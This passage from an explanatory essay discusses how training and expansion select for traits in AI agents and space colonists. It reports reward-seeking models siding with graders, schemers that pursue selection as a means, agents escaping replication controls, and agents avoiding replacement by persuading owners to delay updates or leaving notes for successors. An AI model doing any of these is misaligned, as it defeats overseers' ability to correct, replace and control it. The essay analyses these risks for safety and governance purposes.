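Here *z* is the strength of a trait, *w* is how many copies an individual leaves (in training, how much a response gains in weight), and bars mark averages. The first term on the right is selection. The second is the change in the trait between parent and copy, which is zero when copying is exact.

In a toy example, the reward depended only on the quality of a response. The researchers took a trait that had no effect on quality and made it more common among either good or bad responses. Training made the trait more common when it accompanied good responses and less common when it accompanied bad ones, though the reward rule stayed the same. If no response showed the trait, its frequency could not change. Suppose responses with some trait succeed 60 percent of the time and those without it succeed 50 percent of the time. If training reinforces only successes,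 the ratio of responses with the trait to those without it grows 1.2-fold per round, the same rate at which the fast type took over in the earlier example of spatial sorting. An expansionist tendency could spread this way if it happened to accompany persistence or resourcefulness, even if no developer had rewarded it.

Such changes can be fairly predictable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 318 training runs and uses a replicator equation, a standard formula in which behaviors that do better than average become more common. Its inputs are how common a behavior is before reinforcement learning and how much reward it tends to bring. With one constant fitted to a single run, the equation predicted gains in other runs more accurately than the starting frequencies alone did. Reward also rose in proportion to how much scores still varied between attempts at the same prompt, so progress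 stopped when the scores no longer varied.

These are traits such as particular kinds of misbehavior, whereas reward-seeking is closer to a goal. A reward-seeking model tries to do whatever earns a high score rather than the task its developers intended. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work on every kind of task, such as reward-seeking. A trick that helps with only one of 100 kinds of task gets reinforced in a hundredth of the training, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can get reinforced in all of it. In a simpler toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even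 if it starts out very rare.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Something about the model or its training may explain the difference, but one small replication is not enough to identify it.

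### Whether a means can turn into an end

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests one way selection could distinguish agents that spread as a means from agents that spread as an end. It compares two kinds of model that behave identically during training. A *fitness-seeker* has the goal of doing whatever gets its behavior selected, while a *schemer* has a different long-term goal and seeks selection only because that helps achieve it. The schemer therefore needs an extra step of reasoning, roughly "do this only while it serves my real goal". If that step never changes what the model does in training, it may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

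A patient paperclip maker on an expanding front is in the same position as the schemer. It expands for millions of years so that it can make more paperclips later, but in that time, thinking about paperclips makes no difference to what it does. If its descendants keep learning from experience, they might keep the habit of expanding but lose the goal of making paperclips. Learning would then have turned them into locusts, even if no locust had ever outcompeted them.

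This argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the effect over anything like such a period. It also applies only to agents whose training continues, since agents with fixed weights and well-protected instructions would not lose an unused goal. Such agents would be worse at learning, however, so colonists might have to choose between adapting quickly and keeping the goals they left with. Wanting to be selected is close to wanting to spread only where selection means making more copies, as it would if developers kept whichever agents had the most users.

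### Agents on an expanding front

None of these experiments gives agents empty territory to move into. Pilgrim and colleagues held the population at 20 and Willis and colleagues at 512, and both chose competitors or partners without regard to distance. Jha and colleagues placed some populations on a grid, where programs interacted only with their four nearest neighbors. These populations produced more complex programs than mixed populations did and held up better when some places received more energy than others, but the grid was full from the start. The first successful replicators may have spread across it much as a bacterial colony spreads across a plate, but the main measurements compare whole populations, not the edge of a population with its core.

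The experiments therefore can't show how strongly sorting or surfing would act on AI agents. A direct test would need agents of equal ability with different final goals, a network of unused machines, and a limit on how far each agent could send its copies. For comparison, some runs should regularly shuffle agents between the edge and the center, as in the beetle experiments. The runs would also have to continue after the last machine was occupied, because agents that had spread as a means to another goal would begin to do something else only then.

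## Rules and designs that could counter selection at the front

For expansion to favor agents that spread as hard as they can, four conditions must hold: the first agents to arrive keep what they find, agents differ in their goals, nobody controls which agents make copies, and few newcomers reach the front from elsewhere. Removing any one of these would weaken the selection.

### Deciding who owns territory before anyone reaches it

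In Hanson's model, seeds race because landing first wins the oasis. If every oasis already had an owner, a fast seed would gain nothing by landing on someone else's. Each goal's share of the territory would then depend on how people had divided up the claims, and a colonist could stop to think for a thousand years without losing anything.

Current law favors selection at the front. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for every state to explore and use, and guarantees access to all areas of celestial bodies. It bars nations from appropriating any of it "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", so a country can't claim a star in advance or by settling there. The treaty is less clear about extracted materials, and since 2015 the United States has let its citizens own what they extract. Letting people own what they extract but not the ground it came from rewards whoever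 extracts fastest, which is close to the situation of Hanson's colonists.

The treaty is also hard to enforce. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves*, call it deeply aspirational but weak. The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) considers new treaties or amendments politically unrealistic because too many national interests compete. It also says that voluntary efforts such as the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, have not bound anyone or included all the major space powers. It proposes adding a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of a treaty's members like the one for climate agreements. States could negotiate claims there, but they would still have to reach an agreement. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, find that fewer countries now accept the idea of space as a commons, which makes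 it a poor basis for new rules.

Other proposals would create private property. The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* calls for legal recognition of settlements' land claims on the Moon and Mars. This could strengthen selection, because if title goes to whoever settles first, recognition makes arriving first more valuable. A rule that cancels unused claims after a deadline would have a similar effect. Property rights weaken the race only if people allocate them beforehand, an option that the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours raises in *Space governance*. The nonprofit considers early decisions about property and weapons more promising than trying to delay expansion, which might need more international agreement than anyone could get.

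Even if distant stars are allocated in advance, their owners may have to stop at other people's oases on the way, and would need a right to refuel there. Without one, whoever owned the nearest oases could extort everyone else.

Owners would also need protection many light-years from any court. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, by Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, proposes requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI system. The system would make colonists respect property rights and stop them from destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Since nobody could punish violations afterwards, the system would have to prevent them. Under the proposal, people might have to delay the first launches until they had settled the rules and knew what technology these systems would face.

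The proposal calls for complete reliability. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so to keep the chance of even one failure below 1 percent, each nightwatchman could have no more than about a one-in-10-trillion chance of failing, if failures were independent. Backups and error correction might get close to that for random faults, but they would not help with a mistake in the shared design, which would affect every star at once. A single failure behind the front might not matter much, because well-defended neighbors could contain it. But at the edge, a colony that escaped its nightwatchman could spread quickly into empty space.

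*On owning galaxies* makes the more basic objection that property rights last only as long as someone has the power to uphold them. A superintelligent AI could overthrow the powers that uphold them now, and would have no reason to respect entries in a government database. Nightwatchmen would answer part of this objection, since they would hold the power themselves. But people would have to trust the nightwatchmen's goals completely, so the proposal works only if people already know how to build AI that reliably does what they want.

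Whoever controls the launch sites may decide much of this before any formal agreement exists. A November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's *ForeWord* discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out. Its guest Avi Parrack, who worked on space governance, expected the United States to develop the ability to do so but not use it. A country that controlled access to space could stop a race, but it could also keep the gains for itself, and rivals who expected that might jam its satellites or attack its launch sites.

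### Agreeing on goals before departure

Selection can't favor some goals over others if everyone at the front has the same goal. Hanson describes an extreme version, in which a strong central government keeps all colonists close to one standard personality for a million years. Each colonist works to prevent variation in their neighbors, their descendants and even their future selves. Expansion would be slow if these colonists wanted it to be.

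The agreement has to come early because the center can overrun breakaway groups only while it is still growing quickly. Hanson adds that colonists can dodge long-range weapons by moving unpredictably, which gets easier with distance.

To see how quickly the opportunity closes, suppose a group breaks away and advances at the speed of the illustrative front, 0.0356*c*, and pursuers set out 1,000 years later. If the pursuers advance *k* times as fast, they catch up 1,000/(*k* − 1) years after setting out.

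| Speed of pursuers | Time to catch up | Distance from home |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1,000 years | 71 light-years |
| 10 percent faster | 10,000 years | 390 light-years |
| 1 percent faster | 100,000 years | 3,600 light-years |
| Equally fast | Never | None |

Even if the pursuers catch up, they must still defeat colonies that have had time to build defenses, and they must find every line of colonists, including those that left in other directions.

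An agreement could fix the behavior that determines who spreads fastest without making everyone want the same thing. On the illustrative front, colonists who hold back half their resources lose 3.3 percent of their speed, so they fall behind rivals who hold back less. If everyone holds back half, nobody falls behind, and the front takes only about 95,000 years longer to cross the galaxy, on top of 2.8 million. Colonists could use the resources they held back for whatever they liked. But a group that broke the rule would gain the full 3.3 percent, so someone would still have to enforce it.

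A narrower rule would forbid anyone to create agents with locust values. Carlsmith considers such a ban, along with possible limits on colonization, reproduction, technology or military power. An audience member suggested that banning locusts and allowing every other goal might be enough. Carlsmith agreed that the problem would be easier if only a small range of values were dangerous, but he thought people would still have to examine each of the other ways in which good values could be at a disadvantage.

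Inspectors would struggle to enforce the ban by watching what agents do, because a locust and a patient paperclip maker behave alike until it's too late to stop either. Inspectors would have to find the goal in the agent's program or control how developers built the agent. They would also have to guard against its descendants gradually shifting toward locust values. Error-corrected goals could prevent that shift, but only in agents that kept using them.

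Carlsmith finds these measures frightening, though he thinks some of them may be necessary. He compares them to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Preventing new competitors requires much foresight and control, and people may not get the kind of control they wanted. It could become totalitarian. It could also become merely incompetent, as guilds and monopolies do when they shut out anyone who might do the job better, and learning and experiment could end.

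How much of this risk is worth taking depends on how bad a world of locusts would be. Carlsmith thinks it might not be worthless. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent. If any mind that can model and reflect on itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is less hopeful that they would feel pleasure or be kind to those too weak to return the kindness. He concludes that unrestricted competition could plausibly be so bad that people should not simply allow it, and that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint.

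The risk of choosing the wrong goals favors restricting colonists as little as possible. If all colonists share one complete set of goals, any mistake in it spreads everywhere, and the error correction that protects good goals would also preserve the mistake. A common limit on how many resources colonists may burn leaves more room for error, because they can still disagree about what the rest are for.

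### Keeping people in charge of copying

On Earth, people can still intervene when an agent is copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's paper on evolvable AI proposes measures to "gate replication", so that agents can't multiply without permission. Their summary of the program also calls for regulators to treat model variants as genetic material and change selection pressures so that they don't favor deception and loss of control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research states the central demand more strictly in an announcement, saying that control over reproduction must be centralized, human, and "absolute and complete".

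The standard is this strict because AI systems compete with people for electricity, land and materials. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research argues that an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources vital to human survival, even if it were neither hostile nor unusually intelligent.

Requiring approval also makes agents less useful. Many agents now do large tasks by starting other agents, and having a person approve each one would slow the work down. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues say that this trade-off between usefulness and control makes the danger worse. Companies could reduce the trade-off by having a person approve a budget of copies once for each task, with an expiry date and no right to make further copies. Such a budget works only if the machines running the agents enforce it, since agents that count their own copies could miscount.

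The main objection is Müller and colleagues' own point that imperfect control selects for escape, much as antibiotics select for resistance. Taken literally, this would make the measure hopeless, because no control is perfect. But an escape doesn't have to start a lasting population. What matters is how many successors each escaped copy leaves before someone deletes it. If that number, *R*, averages less than 1, the line dies out, after making an average of

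*R* / (1 − *R*)

further copies. Each of those copies is a chance for a better escaper to arise. Suppose one copy in 1,000 happens to be a variant that can leave more than one successor.

| Successors per escaped copy (*R*) | Further copies per escape | Dangerous variants per 1,000 escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99 |

All three lines die out if nothing changes, yet the last produces about 100 times as many dangerous variants as the first. So imperfect control can still work, but it needs a wide margin, because a defense that barely contains today's escaped agents gives them many chances to improve.

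Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that resists one will probably die from another. Separate controls on AI could work similarly. If one variant in a million could get past a developer's checks, one in a million could get past a cloud company's, and the two abilities were unrelated, only about one in a trillion could get past both. The controls would offer much less protection if one ability defeated all of them. An agent that is very good at finding flaws in software might get past both companies' checks, and developers are selecting for that kind of ability.

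Rana and Singh turn the general demand for control into specific conditions for releasing an agent. An agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. Agents would run in isolated environments, and independent logs would record their riskiest actions. Before release, developers would have to show that the agents shut down when told to, including in unfamiliar situations.

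Signatures would make it possible to refuse an agent as well as to switch it off. Cloud companies could decline to run any version without a valid signature, which would leave unauthorized copies fewer places to run. But anyone with suitable machines could ignore the signatures. Open-weight models are therefore the hardest case, because a developer can't recall weights from other people's computers even after revoking a signature.

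Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, modified weights, reward models and settings. To show why, they cite Continual Harness, an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during a single continuous run. A month after release, an auditor could learn little about such an agent from its pre-release tests.

With good lineage records, auditors could measure selection. To apply Okasha's condition, an auditor could count each version's copies, test them for a tendency such as acquiring more computing power than a task needs, and check whether the tendency correlates with the number of copies. Records can't stop a population from changing, and an escaped agent wouldn't keep any, but auditors could use them to detect that a company was accidentally selecting for expansion while it still controlled the copying.

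Current rules do less than this. Rana and Singh say that AI governance frameworks concentrate on intended use, capability, transparency, oversight and security, and so don't identify the point at which a system becomes an evolving population. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lists models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable systems, but the act doesn't ban self-replication. Developers' policies have treated it mainly as an ability to watch for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 made autonomous replication a research category, below the categories that trigger specific safeguards. Anthropic had used it as a threshold for stricter protections, but in October 2024 replaced that threshold with a broader checkpoint for autonomous work that led to more testing. These rules and policies focus more on whether a model could replicate than on who may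 approve a copy or what that copy may inherit.

### Replacing agents from a common source

A company that regularly replaces its agents with fresh copies of a tested version prevents sorting, much as shuffling did in the beetle experiments. Each replacement removes any changes the old agent acquired while deployed.

The replacement has to happen often enough. Suppose one agent in a million is a variant that leaves 20 percent more copies per round than the standard version. After 25 rounds, about one agent in 10,000 is a variant, but after 75 rounds almost half are. Replacing all the agents every 25 rounds would therefore keep the variant rare. A variant that multiplied ten times as fast as the standard agent would reach half the population in only six rounds, so a company would have to base its schedule on the fastest-spreading variant that is plausible.

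The shuffled beetles spread only slightly more slowly than the others, so mixing seems to have little downside. Companies might lose more by mixing their agents, because agents also learn useful things in the field. They could keep some of that knowledge by reviewing it centrally and adding it to the next version. But a company that copied whatever its most successful agents had learned, without careful review, would bring the traits favored at the edge into the center and spread them to every market.

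Replacement also gives an advantage to agents that avoid it. An agent might persuade its owner to postpone an update, or store notes where its successor would find them. The company can limit this by keeping replacement outside the agent's control and giving new copies only memories that someone has checked.

### Putting slow spreaders ahead of fast ones

Biologists have proposed another way to change who reaches new territory first. Cane toads can reach the Pilbara, a region of northwestern Australia with many species found nowhere else, only by crossing a narrow, dry corridor where the Great Sandy Desert meets the coast. The corridor has little natural water, so the toads would depend on farm dams and cattle troughs. *New Weapons in the Toad Toolkit* (Tingley, Capon and Shine, 2017) describes a plan to keep toads out of this water. Simulations suggested that a waterless strip about 80 kilometers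 wide would stop them, at a cost of roughly $4.5 million.

The strip has to be that wide because toads at the front can travel up to 60 kilometers in one wet season. Phillips, Shine and Tingley therefore proposed a "genetic backburn" in 2016, named after the fires that firefighters light ahead of a blaze to use up its fuel. People would take slow toads from long-settled areas and release them just in front of the barrier. The slow toads would fill the habitat before the fast ones arrived, so the barrier would have to stop only the slow toads and their offspring.

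*Model suggests genetic backburn may inhibit rapid spread of invasive species* (2016) tested a genetic backburn, which adds slow toads, in a simulated two-dimensional world. Without the backburn, dispersal evolved so quickly during the invasion that toads could cross a barrier that would otherwise have stopped them. If the barrier held when they arrived, dispersal then declined and the barrier became more effective. Adding slow toads sped up that decline and kept the fast ones away from the barrier. The backburn never weakened the barrier, but it helped very little if many individuals traveled long distances or if dispersal didn't vary genetically. It helped most when fast dispersers were poor competitors.

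These results complicate the comparison with antibiotics, because a barrier can select for crossing it or for staying away from it. If some toads cross the desert and find empty land beyond, their descendants inherit the traits that helped them cross. If nearly all the toads that try to cross die, the toads that stayed put are the ones that breed. Controls on AI could have either effect. Tight controls would select against attempts at self-copying, because agents that tried would be deleted and leave no successors. Loose controls would let some attempts succeed, which would select for agents that are better at copying themselves.

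Nobody seems to have tried the backburn on real toads, and a 2020 review, *Evolutionary principles guiding amphibian conservation*, called it untested. Tingley and colleagues thought it should work unless something unexpected happened, such as fast toads mating mainly with one another, but they expected strong public and political opposition to releasing toads ahead of an invasion. The barrier has made more progress. In 2024, the Government of Western Australia announced funding for the first phase of a 150-kilometer barrier (*Bold bid to stop southward advance of cane toads to the Pilbara*). Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026) reports a prediction that toads will otherwise invade the Pilbara by 2041 and could occupy three-quarters of it.

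Biologists once hoped that a lungworm would slow the toads' front, since the leading toads usually carry no parasites. But Tingley and colleagues cite evidence that infected toads tend to travel more. They also report that catching toads by hand near the tropical front helps only briefly, because fast toads from nearby soon replace them. Deleting escaped AI agents one by one could fail in the same way if the machines they had used stayed open to new arrivals. Removing the toads' water works better than removing the toads, and the equivalent for AI agents would be securing unguarded computing capacity.

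The backburn would work differently with agents that copy themselves. Slow toads can affect the fast ones by breeding with them, but software agents don't mate, which makes them an extreme version of the case that worried Tingley and colleagues. Slow agents could help only by occupying territory first. That can still work, because fast agents lose the advantage of arriving early when a site is already full. In a market, a developer might offer customers cheap, well-behaved agents before aggressive ones reach them. Customers could still switch, so the well-behaved agents would have to be good at the work.

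In space, the obvious place for a backburn is the near side of a gap that few seeds can cross, such as the edge of a galaxy. Patient colonists could occupy the last stopping points before the gap and refuse to let others launch from them. Like the toad plan, this is vulnerable to long-distance travel. Anyone who can launch directly at another galaxy from far behind the edge could bypass both the gap and the colonists beside it.

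### Markets compared with space

Agents may be easier to inspect before they go to space than before they spread through an economy, because there may be few launches and each has an obvious moment for inspection. But distance leaves hardly any way to correct a mistake after launch. In an economy, supervisors can reach agents within seconds, but there are many developers and no clear moment of departure.

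| Measure | Markets and networks | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to unoccupied territory | Mostly in place, except where computers are poorly secured | Useful only if people allocate them before launch and probes can enforce them |
| Common goals or a ban on locusts | Hard, because many developers build and modify agents | More feasible if few groups can launch, but only before they leave |
| Human approval of copying | Practical for company models, weak for open-weight ones | Practical for the first launch and for colonies near home |
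| Replacement from a common source | Cheap, and already common | Too slow with ships; possible by radio if colonies accept updates |
| Slow spreaders placed ahead | Weak, because any machine is within reach | Possible at wide gaps, unless others can launch across them |

Requiring approval for copying shows the effect of distance most clearly. Suppose every colony on the illustrative front had to ask Earth for permission before launching its seeds. Each colony spends 500 years growing anyway, so one within 250 light-years of Earth could send its request on landing and have an answer in time. At 1,000 light-years, the answer would take 2,000 years, which would lengthen a generation from 776 years to 2,276. Colonists who didn't ask would advance almost three times as fast. Requiring human approval would therefore cause no delay close to Earth but would severely handicap colonies that complied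 farther out, where nobody could enforce it. A nightwatchman on the probe could answer at once, which is the practical reason for sending the enforcer along.

For AI agents in the economy, the easiest measures are those that companies and cloud providers can adopt without a treaty. They can regularly replace agents with fresh copies of tested versions, refuse to run unsigned agents, and secure idle machines. Each measure also has an ordinary commercial use, such as preventing theft or fixing faults, so adopting them puts a company at less of a disadvantage against careless rivals than slowing down would. These measures don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, so controlling those agents would depend more on law.

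Interstellar expansion leaves less room for trial and error, but people have more time to prepare. By Ord's estimate, waiting a century to agree on claims and limits would put only about one part in 50 million of the reachable universe out of range. But it would be hard to get everyone to wait. *How to make the future better* gives the ability to grab unowned resources within the solar system as one reason space governance could matter. A group that grabbed them could be ready to launch long before its rivals. Any agreement about interstellar expansion may therefore have to begin with who may use the asteroids, the Moon and the sunlight near Earth.
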